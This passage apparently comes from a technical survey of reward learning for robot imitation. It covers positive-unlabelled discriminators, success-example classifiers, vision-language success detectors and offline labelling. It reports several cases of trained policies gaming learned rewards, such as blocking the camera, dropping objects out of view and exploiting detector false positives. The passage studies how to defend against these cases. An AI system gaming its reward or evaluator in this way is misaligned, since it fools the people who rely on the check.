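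Left alone, training would drive the estimate even lower. The lowest possible total, −0.5, belongs to a discriminator that accepts every expert state and no agent state. In the block-lifting example, this is the discriminator that looks only at the lighting. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, therefore clip the bracket at zero:

$$\tilde R_{PU} = \eta R_E^{+} + \max\{0,\; R_\pi^{-}-\eta R_E^{-}\}.$$

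The discriminator that relies on lighting now has a risk of 0, no better than a discriminator that accepts all expert states and exactly the successful half of the agent's states.

Training does more than clip the bracket. For each small batch of data, the program computes the bracket. If it is at least −β, the program updates the network as usual to lower the whole risk. If it is below −β, the program instead updates the network to raise the bracket, which undoes some of the overfitting. The slack β allows for noise in small batches, and Kiryo and colleagues set it to 0 in their experiments.

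Kiryo and colleagues showed the effect on handwritten digits, with 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled digits of both kinds. With a large network and no clipping, the estimated risk on the training data went negative while the risk on new digits rose. The clipped version avoided this and ended with a lower risk on new digits than an ordinary classifier trained on 100 even and 50 odd digits. Clipping makes the estimate slightly too high on average, but they prove that this bias shrinks exponentially as the amount of data grows.

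*Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) still takes the estimator as a starting point. *Collective Loss Function for Positive and Unlabeled Learning* (2020) argues that minimising such estimators penalises the negative examples too little. In reward learning, this would mean rewarding the agent for some of its failures.

### Before the agent's first success

Kiryo and colleagues assume a fixed dataset and a known class prior. Neither assumption holds for a robot arm at the start of training. The arm never lifts the block, so the true share of successes is 0. If the team has set η to 0.5, the bracket is −0.5 for a discriminator that correctly accepts every expert state and rejects every agent state. The corrective steps then push the discriminator to accept agent states, all of which are failures, or to reject expert states. If it still accepts every expert state, it must accept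 half of the agent states to bring the bracket to zero.

PURL uses the logarithmic loss, for which the requirement takes a different form. The loss for a state labelled "failure" is −log(1 − D), which is also GAIL's reward. Keeping the bracket at or above zero therefore means that

$$\text{average reward of agent states} \;\ge\; \eta \times \text{average reward of expert states}.$$

With η = 0.5, the average reward for the agent's states must be at least half the average for the expert's, even if the agent has never succeeded. If the discriminator scores expert states 0.99, each gets a reward of 4.6, so the agent's states must average at least 2.3. If the agent's states all have the same score, it must be at least 0.9. The required score is lower when the discriminator is less confident. If expert states score 0.7, the agent's need only 0.45, which still counts as failure at a threshold of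 0.5.

This extra reward isn't necessarily harmful. In episodes of fixed length, adding the same bonus to every state doesn't change which behaviour is best, so the effect depends on which failures get more reward than others. Xu and Denil point out that the loss encourages the network to classify a certain share of the agent's states as positive, but the network's own tendencies determine which ones. If it favours states in which the gripper is close to the block, the agent learns to approach the block. GAIL provides no such guidance once its discriminator separates expert and agent perfectly. However, the extra reward teaches the agent nothing useful if the network favours states with a certain shadow.

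### PURL for imitation

Xu and Denil call the imitation half of their method nn-PUGAIL. Its discriminator looks only at states and minimises

$$-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D(s)] + \max\Big\{-\beta,\; -\mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}[\log(1-D(s))]+\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log(1-D(s))]\Big\}.$$

The 2020 conference version of the method is the better one to implement because it corrects two errors in the 2019 preprint. The preprint's written-out loss swaps expert and agent data in the second term, and its pseudocode gives the same update whether or not the bracketed expression is too low.

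Xu and Denil used three simulated tasks: walking with a standard two-legged walker, lifting a toy banana from a tray with a Kinova Jaco robot arm, and stacking a red cube on a blue one with the same arm. Expert policies trained on the true reward supplied 50 trajectories each for walking and lifting, and 200 for stacking. In the arm tasks, the discriminator received images from two cameras, while the policy received exact positions and joint angles, which makes learning easier than it would be on a real robot. All episodes had a fixed length, so GAIL's positive reward did not introduce termination bias.

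The comparison covered plain GAIL, GAIL with heavy image augmentation, the positive-unlabelled loss without clipping, and nn-PUGAIL, with five training runs each. Image augmentation randomly crops, flips and recolours the input images to keep the discriminator from relying on incidental details. On the walker, all four methods came close to the expert. On lifting, plain GAIL overfitted from the start and the policy did not learn. nn-PUGAIL learned much faster than augmented GAIL and nearly matched the expert. On stacking, GAIL's discriminator began to overfit after 10 million steps. nn-PUGAIL reached a much higher peak performance but still fell short of the expert.

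Xu and Denil also tracked how often each discriminator classified states as successful while the arm learned to lift. GAIL's discriminator kept accepting the demonstrations it had trained on but accepted fewer and fewer new demonstrations from the same expert, which is direct evidence of memorisation. With η = 0.5, nn-PUGAIL's discriminator accepted all the new demonstrations and almost none of a separate set of failures. It also accepted more of the agent's states as the policy improved.

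By the end it accepted about half of the states, which Xu and Denil describe as correctly approximating the class prior. But the loss pushes the accepted share towards the assumed prior, so the match does not show that half of the states were successful.

The preprint states that the change of labels largely eliminates overfitting in GAIL. The more cautious conference version compares the methods at their peak and reports that nn-PUGAIL's performance on the arm tasks eventually levels off and declines. A team using the method would need some way to decide when to stop training.

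### Switching off an unreliable reward

The other half of PURL starts from different data. Suppose people have rated some recorded states, and a network r_φ has learned to predict the ratings. Its predictions are reliable near the rated states but can be badly wrong elsewhere, and a policy trained on them tends to find the states where they are too high. Xu and Denil train a discriminator with the same loss as before, but with rated states as the positives. A positive now means that the predicted reward is reliable in that state. The discriminator acts as a gate:

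$$r(s)=\begin{cases} r_\phi(s) & \text{if } D(s)>0.5,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For example, a predicted reward of 0.9 becomes 0 if D is 0.3. The gate works only if rewards are never negative, because otherwise an agent could avoid a penalty by moving into unfamiliar states. It can also set the reward to 0 for good behaviour that is unlike anything in the rated data.

These tests used the true reward in place of human ratings. The rated trajectories came from policies at every stage of training, from random movement to expert level. There were again 50 for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking. One baseline used the predicted reward alone. A stronger one trained several reward networks from different starting weights and used their lowest prediction. A third had a gate that treated all the agent's states as negative.

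On the walker, every gated method did well. The single reward network stopped improving early. The ensemble did better at first but then deteriorated because none of its members predicted reliably in the new states, and taking the minimum of their predictions helps only if at least one is low where the true reward is low. On lifting, only the clipped positive-unlabelled gate produced policies that matched those trained on the true reward. On stacking, it also reached the best possible performance, while the gate trained with negative labels improved early and then got worse.

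The policies trained on the predicted reward alone found a different exploit on each task. The walker held a walking pose without moving. In the lifting task, the arm dropped the banana but still received a high reward because the gripper was outside the camera's view. In the stacking task, the arm blocked the camera's view of all the objects. In each case, the positive-unlabelled gate cut the reward to zero or close to it. These examples were selected, so they do not show how often the gate catches an exploit, but measurements on the lifting task agree with them. The ungated network overestimated the reward, the gate with negative labels caused large underestimates, and the positive-unlabelled gate with η = 0.5 had the smallest errors.

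The slack β was 0.7 for the stacking task and 0 in all the other experiments, so on stacking the correction began only when the bracket fell below −0.7. The gate's success on stacking is therefore weaker evidence for strict clipping than its success on lifting.

### A class prior that stays fixed

PURL uses the same recordings as GAIL and drops GAIL's assumption that every attempt is a failure. Xu and Denil conclude that PURL improves results "without introducing any additional assumptions", but it needs a value for η, which the derivation assumes is known. They searched for a good value on each task and held it fixed throughout training, although they acknowledge that the true share should rise as the policy improves.

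On lifting, the discriminator classified every trajectory as a failure when η was low and as a success when η was high. At 0.5, it classified both new demonstrations and known failures correctly, and the resulting policy was the best. Choosing η by the policy's performance requires the true reward or a person to check the results. This is easy in a simulator but may be difficult for a team that is learning a reward because it doesn't have one.

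It may be more accurate to think of η as a control on how strongly the loss resists overfitting, because the selected values do not look like estimates of how often the agent succeeds. For imitation, they were 0.25 on the walker, 0.5 on lifting and 0.7 on stacking. Yet the agent came close to the expert on the walker and never reached the expert's level on stacking. Orsini and colleagues treated the loss as one regulariser among several and found it the best for human demonstrations.

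A fixed η also brings back the decay that the method is meant to prevent. *DEDPUL* (2019), a method for positive-unlabelled classification, uses Bayes' rule to give the probability that an unlabelled example is positive. In the notation used here, it is

$$D^*(s)=\frac{\eta\,p_E(s)}{p_\pi(s)}.$$

The earlier discriminator's only input is whether the block is in the air at the end of an episode. Every demonstration ends with a raised block, so p_E is 1 for that state, and p_π is the fraction of the agent's attempts that succeed. The table gives the ideal score for a raised block.

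| Attempts that succeed | GAIL | η fixed at 0.5 | η equal to the true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.56 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

With η fixed at 0.5, the score for success falls once more than half of the attempts succeed, and ends at the same value as GAIL's. When fewer than half succeed, the formula gives a value above 1, which shows that the assumed share is too high. Training then raises the scores of failures instead. The replay buffer slows the decay because it keeps old failures. Xu and Denil suspect that the changing dataset causes the late decline in performance. The table shows one way this could happen, though they did not test this explanation.

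Kiryo and colleagues tested wrong class priors, using values between 80% and 120% of the true share. On handwritten digits, every error hurt performance, and values that were too low hurt more than those that were too high. On the other three datasets, a value slightly above the true share did as well as the correct one or better, probably because a higher η strengthens the protection against overfitting. Small errors therefore seem tolerable, but in reward learning the true share can go from 0 to nearly 1 during a single training run.

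*A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023) reports that its results were not sensitive to η. Its method learns from a stored dataset, in which the share of successes doesn't change. It uses the positive-unlabelled loss only to select states that are safe to treat as failures, then trains a second discriminator on those states. Both differences probably reduce the effect of a wrong η. ORIL, by Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, and *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) also apply a positive-unlabelled loss to stored data.

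### Estimating the share of successes

Xu and Denil suggest replacing the fixed η with a schedule or a running estimate. However, *Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions* (Jain and White, 2016) shows that the data generally don't determine a unique estimate without further conditions. For example, if half of the agent's states look like the expert's, the true share of successes could be 50%, but it could also be 30% if the other 20% are failures that look exactly like successes. The data can't rule this out because nobody has labelled the failures.

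Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (a different Garg from the first author of *IQ-Learn*), get round this with an assumption that is often realistic. They train a classifier to separate labelled positives from unlabelled data and assume that, above some score, it finds only true positives. For a threshold c, let q_E(c), q_π(c) and q_F(c) be the shares of expert states, agent states and failures that score at least c. Then

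$$\frac{q_\pi(c)}{q_E(c)}=\eta+(1-\eta)\,\frac{q_F(c)}{q_E(c)}.$$

The ratio equals η if no failures are above the threshold, and is too high otherwise. The method, *Best Bin Estimation*, therefore selects the threshold with the lowest ratio on data the classifier was not trained on, allowing for sampling error. If 90% of expert states and 60% of agent states pass a low threshold, the ratio is 0.67, and if 40% and 20% pass a higher one, it is 0.5. In the lifting task, the block might be clearly in the air in the states above the higher threshold.

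Garg, Wu and colleagues then alternate between estimating the share and retraining the classifier. In each round, they rank the unlabelled examples by their loss under the label "negative", discard the estimated share of positives from the top of the ranking, and train on the rest as negatives. AGILE's filter is similar, but this method estimates how much to discard. Alternating improved both the estimate and the classifier on image and text data. Researchers have since used the estimator in other fields, including in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026), which trains a system to write medical reports.

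A team could rerun the estimate as the replay buffer changes, but it would fail in the case that most needs a correction. If lighting distinguishes the demonstrations from the agent's experience, as in the block-lifting example, the classifier can give high scores only to the demonstrations. Many expert states then pass the threshold and no agent states do, so the estimated share is 0 however often the arm succeeds. With η = 0, the expert terms disappear from the positive-unlabelled risk, and the best discriminator labels everything a failure. The estimate is useful only if the classifier can't distinguish the expert's successes from the agent's.

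### When the agent succeeds in its own way

Positive-unlabelled methods usually assume that the labelled positives are a random sample of all positives. Dai, Li and colleagues (2023) note in *GradPU* that this assumption often fails in practice. In imitation, the assumption requires the agent's successes to look like the expert's. If the expert always grips the block from the left and the agent learns to grip it from the right, the demonstrations contain no match for the agent's successes. The term ηR_E⁻ then removes the wrong states from the error, and the loss treats lifts from the right as failures unless the network generalises from one side to the other.

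In *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Wang, Du and Xu (2023) treat the demonstrations as unlabelled, so that not every demonstration has to be good.

To test a mismatch, Xu and Denil recorded the lifting task's training data with 5-centimetre cubes around the banana, then trained the policy with blocks measuring 4 by 4 by 8 centimetres in their place. People hardly notice the difference, but a discriminator can use it to separate expert from agent perfectly. The clipped positive-unlabelled versions did better than the versions with negative labels, both for imitation and for the gate, and the gated reward still gave nearly optimal performance.

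The derivation does not explain this success, because no agent state here looks exactly like a demonstrated one and so, strictly speaking, the share of positives is 0. More likely, the clipped loss discourages the discriminator from rejecting all the agent's states by their block shape, and the states it accepts tend to resemble the demonstrations in other ways. This effect depends on the network and the images, and Xu and Denil tested only one small change on one task.

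Dai and colleagues show that, even when the labelled positives are a fair sample, the loss trains the network to accept them while also pushing it to reject the hidden positives, which may look almost identical. The two effects cancel on average, but a flexible network can do both by changing its score sharply between neighbouring examples. When they trained a classifier to treat all unlabelled digits as negative, its error on new positives began to rise after about three passes through the data, while its error on the labelled positives kept falling. They report similar overfitting with the clipped estimator.

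Their remedy gives extra weight to badly fitted positives and adds a gradient penalty, which many GAIL implementations already use. Changing the labels therefore doesn't remove the need to regularise the discriminator. Xu and Denil used image augmentation for every discriminator except the plain GAIL baseline, so their results don't show how well the positive-unlabelled loss would work without augmentation.

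## Learning from examples of success alone

Xu and Denil's imitation method still starts from recordings of an expert at work. Showing only the result is often easier. For example, a person can put the block on a shelf by hand and photograph it. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, point out that this person need not know how the robot should do the task. The person may use two arms where the robot has one, or find suitable pictures on the internet. Several pictures can also describe a goal that no single picture captures. If a book may go into any empty slot on a shelf, the pictures can show different slots, and the robot can use the nearest.

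### A success classifier trained once

The basic procedure trains a classifier on pictures of success and failure, freezes it, and uses the logarithm of the probability of success it predicts as the reward. Reinforcement learning then moves the policy towards high-scoring states, whether or not they show success.

*End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) shows this result on a pushing task. The robot had to push a green object onto a red marker, but it learned to move its arm in a peculiar way that raised the classifier's output to 1.0 without solving the task. The negative examples included nothing like this movement, so training had never taught the classifier to give it a low score. To prevent such errors in advance, a team would need examples of failure from every part of the space the robot can reach.

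### Adding the policy's own states as negatives

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (VICE; Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) collects those failures during training. It runs GAIL's loop with success examples in place of demonstrations, so the states that the policy visits become the negatives. If the arm reaches a pose that the classifier wrongly scores as a success, that pose becomes a negative example and its score falls.

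The classifier has a fixed form,

$$D(s,a)=\frac{p_\theta(s,a)}{p_\theta(s,a)+\pi(a\mid s)},$$

in which training adjusts only p_θ. The reward is the log-odds of D, which simplifies to log p_θ(s,a) − log π(a|s). The first term rewards likely success, and the second is a bonus for randomness in the policy.

Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a classifier trained once, using negatives from a random policy. The table gives the average final distance from the goal over five runs. The last column shows results for an agent that received a true reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere.

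| Task | Success examples | Classifier trained once | VICE | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, from images | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Four-legged "ant" | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing, from images | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The ant starts 3 metres from its goal, so the classifier that was trained only once brought it hardly any closer. VICE even beat the true reward on two tasks. Fu and colleagues attribute this to VICE's more gradual reward, which gives the agent some guidance before it first reaches the goal.

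These results come from a version in which the agent aims to succeed at every step. In another version, it aims to succeed at least once, which suits tasks such as throwing. When a simulated arm threw a block at a target, with success probabilities set by hand, the block's average distance from the target was about the same under both versions (0.59 and 0.61), but its closest approach was 0.36 under the first and 0.25 under the second.

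### Why a true success scores 0.5

The score for a true success drops in VICE for the same reason as in GAIL. If each training batch holds equal numbers of success examples and visited states, then once every visited state looks like a success example, half of the training labels for a true success are "failure", so the score that best fits the labels is 0.5. The score stays somewhat higher while some visited states are not successes, such as those in which the arm is still reaching for the block.

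Failures still score close to 0, so successes rank above them, but a team can't use a fixed threshold on D to count successes. The positive-unlabelled correction would restore the score of successes to 1 only if the team knew what share of the visited states were successes.

Like GAIL's discriminator, the classifier may also separate the examples from the visited states perfectly, which leaves the policy with no indication of which visited state is closest to success. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *MURAL*, address this by fitting two models for each state, one with the state added as a success and one with it added as a failure. If p₁ is the first model's probability of success and p₀ the second's probability of failure, the reward is

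$$r(s)=\frac{p_1}{p_1+p_0}.$$

If the model does not generalise between states, a state visited n times without success has p₁ = 1/(n + 1) and p₀ = 1, so its reward is 1/(n + 2). The reward is 0.5 for an unvisited state and 0.1 after eight failed visits, which encourages exploration. A network that generalises also gives more reward to states that resemble the success examples. Fitting two models per state takes a lot of computation, so Li and colleagues train a network in advance to make these adjustments quickly.

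### Asking a person about a few states

VICE needed hundreds or thousands of success examples, and its learning algorithm needed too many steps for a real robot. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, reduced both. They used soft actor-critic, drew negative examples from its replay buffer, and, at fixed intervals, asked a person whether the highest-scoring image since the last question showed success.

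A common alternative is to ask the person about the images the classifier is least certain about. Singh and colleagues found that this worked less well, because the policy exploits false positives and only high-scoring images can be false positives. If the person says an image shows success, it is added to the success examples; otherwise it stays a negative, as VICE already labels it. The published procedure also leaves confirmed successes in the replay buffer, so they can still appear as negatives.

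The real-robot experiments used a seven-jointed Sawyer arm, camera images and 80 pictures of successful outcomes per task. The table gives success rates over ten trials. "Queries only" uses the person's answers but does not treat all visited states as negatives. The query counts apply to the two methods that use queries.

| Task | Queries | Robot time | Classifier trained once | VICE | Queries only | VICE with queries |
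|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 1.5 hours | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 4 hours | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | 3 hours | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

For the mug, the person labelled about one image in 250. The combination is clearly better than the classifier trained once, but the ranking of the two middle methods is less certain. In simulation, the results of both middle methods varied widely between training runs, and VICE without queries solved a similar pushing task in all five runs.

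### Predicting future success directly

A classifier of finished states leaves a separate algorithm to learn which earlier states lead to success. Eysenbach and colleagues combine the two. Their method, *recursive classification of examples* (RCE), trains one network C(s,a) so that its odds, C/(1 − C), equal the discounted probability of future success:

$$\frac{C(s,a)}{1-C(s,a)}=(1-\gamma)\,p(\text{success}\mid s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{C(s',a')}{1-C(s',a')}\right].$$

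If the arm is holding the block up and will do so forever, the odds are 1 and C is 0.5, which is the intended value this time. With a discount of 0.99, the odds twenty steps earlier are 0.82, so C is 0.45.

Nobody has supplied p(success|s), so RCE uses the success examples instead. Let s\* be an example and a\* an action that the current policy would take there. For a recorded step from s to s′, let w be the network's current odds at s′. The loss is

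$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(C(s^*,a^*);\,1\big)+(1+\gamma w)\,\mathrm{CE}\Big(C(s,a);\,\frac{\gamma w}{1+\gamma w}\Big),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy between the network's output and the label after the semicolon. Success examples get the label 1. A step into a state with odds of 1 gets the label 0.99/1.99, or about 0.5, and a step into a hopeless state gets 0. The policy then learns to choose actions with a high C.

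This requires an assumption about where the examples came from. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(\text{success}\mid s)=\frac{p_U(s\mid\text{success})\;p_U(\text{success})}{p_U(s)},$$

where p_U(s) is how often the user visited a state, successfully or not. Success pictures don't reveal this, so RCE assumes that the user visited states as often as they occur in the robot's data. Suppose half the pictures show an object on a high shelf and half on a low one, but the robot's data contain the low shelf nine times as often. RCE then infers that the high shelf is nine times as likely to count as success, even if the user has no preference.

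Eysenbach and colleagues also analyse a version that assumes the worst possible p_U. Its best policy tries to reach many of the success examples rather than just the easiest, which protects against a few mislabelled pictures. They show that RCE with freshly collected data can lead to this solution under stronger assumptions. But if any slot on the shelf will do, there is no reason to make the robot use them all.

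With 200 success examples per task, RCE outperformed VICE, SQIL, PURL and the other baselines on all seven simulated manipulation tasks. SQIL, the strongest baseline, made progress only on the two easiest tasks, and none of the baselines made any progress on picking an object from a bin or hammering a nail. Most of these baselines were designed for full demonstrations, so the results mainly show that such methods adapt poorly to success examples. RCE itself fails when given full expert trajectories, probably because it labels every state in them a success, including the first.

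RCE learned from camera images to reach for objects of unfamiliar sizes and to clear an object off a table, but it struggled with harder tasks. Its probabilities are also poorly calibrated. They can rank actions, but they are not a reliable way to decide when the robot has finished.

### Success detectors built on vision-language models

Recent work often replaces the photographs with a written instruction. A vision-language model takes the instruction and video frames of the robot's attempt as input and judges whether the robot succeeded. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods that use such general-purpose models to assess robots, including many that judge success.

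Freezing one of these models and training a policy on its verdicts repeats the plain procedure with a classifier trained on far more data. Liang and colleagues note that the model can reject only the kinds of failed ending that its negative examples cover. They cite CriticHack, a study in which training a policy against a frozen learned reward could raise both the policy's success rate and the number of times it handled the wrong object.

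The false-positive rate, the share of failures that a detector accepts, therefore matters most for training. Published tests often report *balanced accuracy* instead, the average of a detector's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures. This determines only the sum of the two error rates:

$$\text{false-positive rate}+\text{false-negative rate}=2\,(1-\text{balanced accuracy}).$$

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 detectors on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, which means its false-positive and false-negative rates average 23%. The false-positive rate alone could be higher, because the models tend to predict success when the evidence is ambiguous. On assembly tasks, where success depends on contact that is hard to see, no detector's balanced accuracy exceeded 0.60.

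A false positive rate of 23% is most harmful early in training, when few attempts succeed. If 5 of 100 attempts succeed, the detector rewards about 4 of them along with 22 of the 95 failures, so most of the rewarded attempts are failures.

Detectors do better on familiar robots. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) fine-tuned a model on 52,598 recorded episodes. On a type of robot included in training, the model's balanced accuracy was 95.2%, so its false-positive rate was at most 9.6%. On robots and laboratories absent from the fine-tuning data, its balanced accuracy was 78.2%, so its false-positive rate could be as high as 43.6%. The actual rate was probably much lower, because the model tended to underestimate the chance of success. On the same episodes, GPT-6 Astra scored 77.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.9%, although they received fewer frames.

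Specialised training does not seem to solve the problem. Chen's starting model scored 79.4% on the unfamiliar robots, slightly better than the fine-tuned one. In *FailBench*, all five specialised models that allowed the comparison did worse than the general models they were built from.

Performance on one dataset can also be misleading. *TOPReward* (2026) reports an area under the ROC curve of 0.930 for Robometer-4B, a trained detector. This is the probability that a random success scores higher than a random failure. Chen measured 0.777 for the same detector on other recordings. *TOPReward*'s own method reached 0.965 on its test set without any reward training, by using the probabilities that a general model assigns to its possible answers.

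These probabilities also allow a stricter threshold. *VLAW* (2026) found that asking its model for a plain yes or no produced too many false positives, and reduced them substantially by accepting an attempt only when the probability of "yes" exceeded 0.8. But a stricter threshold can't correct confident mistakes. In an example from *RoboReward* (2026), an attempt to put a toy monkey on a towel ended with the monkey still held above it. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model trained for robotics, gave this attempt 5 out of 5.

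Chen has not yet tested RoboJev as a training reward. Its accuracy on recorded attempts may not carry over to training, because a policy in training changes its behaviour in response to the detector's errors.

### When to record demonstrations instead

Success examples are enough when the end state clearly shows whether the task is done and the robot can reach that state by trial and error. The mug, cloth and book tasks meet both conditions. Taking 80 photographs and answering at most 75 yes-or-no questions requires less skill than steering a robot arm through the task.

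Demonstrations are worth collecting when the robot is unlikely to reach the goal by itself, because they show the intermediate steps. They also help when it matters how the robot does the task, since a photograph of a full glass does not show whether the robot spilled water while pouring. The end state may not be enough even to judge success. On unfamiliar robots, the area under the curve for Chen's detector fell from 0.890 to 0.776 when the detector received only final frames.

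A team unsure whether to collect photographs of success or demonstrations can start with photographs and use the method of Singh and colleagues, which asks a person whether the robot's most promising states are successes. If the person keeps answering no, the robot is probably not reaching success by itself, and a few demonstrations are likely to help more than additional photographs.

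## Labelling a stored dataset for offline reinforcement learning

Asking a person about a robot's best attempts works only if the robot can keep making attempts. A team may have 200 demonstrations, 8,000 old recordings from the same arm and no time to run the robot. Cloning only the demonstrations wastes the recordings, but adding the recordings makes the policy copy their failures. *Offline reinforcement learning* trains a policy on a fixed dataset of recorded steps and can learn from both successes and failures, but it needs a reward for every step.

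If the value network overestimates an action that isn't in the dataset, an offline learner can't correct the estimate by trying the action, as a robot arm training online would. Offline algorithms are therefore *pessimistic*, meaning that they penalise or avoid actions that are rare or absent in the dataset.

### Contrast, label, train

Offline reinforced imitation learning (ORIL), the method of Żołna and colleagues, has three steps.

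1. Train a reward network R(s) to tell observations in the demonstrations from observations in the store.
2. Label every step in both sets with the network's output.
3. Run offline reinforcement learning on the result.

The third step uses critic-regularised regression. A critic learns to estimate the value of each action from the labels, and the policy clones a stored action only if its estimated value is higher than that of the action the policy would have chosen. The policy can therefore learn a good approach to the block from a failed episode without copying the fumble that followed. The choice of algorithm matters a great deal. Off-policy GAIL, which was designed for online learning, ended with returns close to zero on the same kind of data.

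The stored dataset contains successes, and an ordinary classifier would learn to give them low rewards. ORIL's default version therefore uses the same positive-unlabelled loss as PURL, but without the non-negative estimator's clipping. It fixes η at 0.5, which is easier to justify for a stored dataset than for an agent that improves during training.

If the reward network trains on every stored observation, the loss alone doesn't stop it from memorising them and giving each a reward of 0, including the successes. ORIL therefore trains the reward network on half of the stored data and the policy on all of it, so the network has never seen half of the observations it labels. ORIL also augments the images heavily.

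TRAIL, an alternative to the positive-unlabelled loss, uses the first ten observations of each episode. Nothing relevant to the task has happened by then, so the network should not be able to tell demonstrations from unlabelled episodes. If its average score on these observations is higher for the demonstrations, training adds the same loss on them with the sign reversed. In the block-lifting example, this would penalise a network that relied on the lighting.

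### How much ORIL gains over cloning

Żołna and colleagues tested ORIL on four tasks with a simulated Jaco arm, using camera images and 8,000 episodes per task. They selected each successful episode as a demonstration with probability 1/16, which gave 161 to 298 demonstrations per task. They report that about 25% of episodes succeeded, but the demonstration counts imply 32% to 60%. The table gives returns on two of the tasks, averaged over three training runs. The maximum return is 400.

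| Training method | Slide | Stack banana |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning the demonstrations | 181 | 129 |
| Cloning everything | 103 | 210 |
| Fixed rewards (1 for demonstrations, 0 for the store) | 58 | 208 |
| Learned reward, neither correction | 173 | 232 |
| Learned reward with TRAIL | 224 | 178 |
| Learned reward with positive-unlabelled loss | 214 | 257 |
| True rewards | 312 | 300 |

ORIL beat both kinds of behaviour cloning on all four arm tasks. On Slide, it reached 69% of the result with true rewards, so the claim that it closely approaches those results is generous for that task. Fixed rewards, the offline counterpart of SQIL, did worse on Slide than behaviour cloning on the whole dataset.

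Nine control tasks used joint readings instead of images. Each had a store of 40 to 3,000 episodes and between 1 and 53 demonstrations. ORIL beat cloning on five tasks, roughly tied with cloning everything on three, and lost on one. It was also less sensitive to poor data. Doubling the store for a walking task with episodes from weak policies raised ORIL's score from 829 to 836, while the score for cloning everything fell from 396 to 248. On a humanoid running task, the same change lowered ORIL's score by 27%.

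### Giving the store zero reward

A much simpler rule is to leave out the reward network and give every stored step the lowest possible reward. In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) call this rule UDS and study it for a small dataset with true rewards and a large one without.

The error it introduces is easy to derive. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let f(s,a) be the fraction of recordings of a state-action pair that carry their true reward r(s,a). The other recordings carry 0, so the average label is f·r, which is too low by (1 − f)r. Let d_data and d_π be the occupancy measures of the combined data and of the learned policy, each scaled to sum to 1. The policy's true improvement over the data is the improvement according to the labels minus

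$$\text{bias}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\big(d_{\text{data}}(s,a)-d_\pi(s,a)\big)\,\big(1-f(s,a)\big)\,r(s,a).$$

The bias is large when the policy abandons good behaviour because that behaviour is labelled 0. Suppose a tenth of the data shows a clumsy grip, labelled with its true reward of 0.5 per step, and the rest shows a firm grip, labelled 0 although its true reward is 1. A policy that switches entirely to the clumsy grip raises the average label from 0.05 to 0.5 but lowers the average true reward from 0.95 to 0.5.

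The bias does no harm if the labelled steps are a random sample of all steps. Then f is the same everywhere, every reward shrinks by the same factor, and the ranking of policies does not change. The bias is also small if the store consists mostly of failures, whose true reward is close to 0. It also matters less in long tasks with few labelled steps. In the bound that Yu and colleagues prove, the error from having too little data grows with the square of the horizon, 1/(1 − γ), while the reward bias grows only linearly. A large enough store can then reduce the total error even though its labels are wrong.

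The tests on Hopper used a labelled dataset of 10,000 steps and a stored dataset of about a million, and varied the quality of both. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy. A score of 100 is roughly expert level. The filtered version keeps only the stored steps with a high estimated value.

| Labelled data | Store | Labelled data only | Zero reward | Zero reward, filtered | True rewards |
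|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 106.1 | 112.3 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 | 38.9 |
| Random | Medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 63.5 | 69.8 |
| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 101.2 | 102.8 |

Zero rewards hurt performance in two of the six cases. The wrong labels were probably the cause with medium labels and a random store, but not with expert labels and a medium store, where true rewards did just as badly. The strangest result is in the last row, where the policy came close to expert level even though every expert step had a reward of 0 and the only steps with informative rewards came from random movement. The policy can't have learned from the labels which behaviour to copy. The size of the store mattered, however. With only 10,000 expert steps in it, zero rewards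 scored 10.0 and true rewards scored 71.9.

Yu and colleagues also point out that in a set of door and drawer tasks, about 60% of the steps they labelled 0 came from successful behaviour, yet the method worked well on average. The results for individual tasks weaken this argument. For closing a door, where 99% of the shared data succeeded, the success rate was 12% with zero rewards and 48% with true rewards. For closing a drawer, where 92% succeeded, the rate was 99.6% with zero rewards, but the labelled data alone already gave 99.0%.

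The evidence is better on ten camera-based tasks of lifting and placing objects. Training with zero rewards gave an average success rate of 67%, compared with 61% for the labelled data alone and 66% for true rewards. Filtering raised the average to 75%.

This seems to contradict ORIL's tests, in which fixed rewards performed poorly. One difference is that Yu and colleagues keep the true rewards for their labelled data, whereas the fixed rule in ORIL's tests gives a reward of 1 to every demonstrated observation, including those from before the arm has done anything useful. The two groups also used different offline algorithms.

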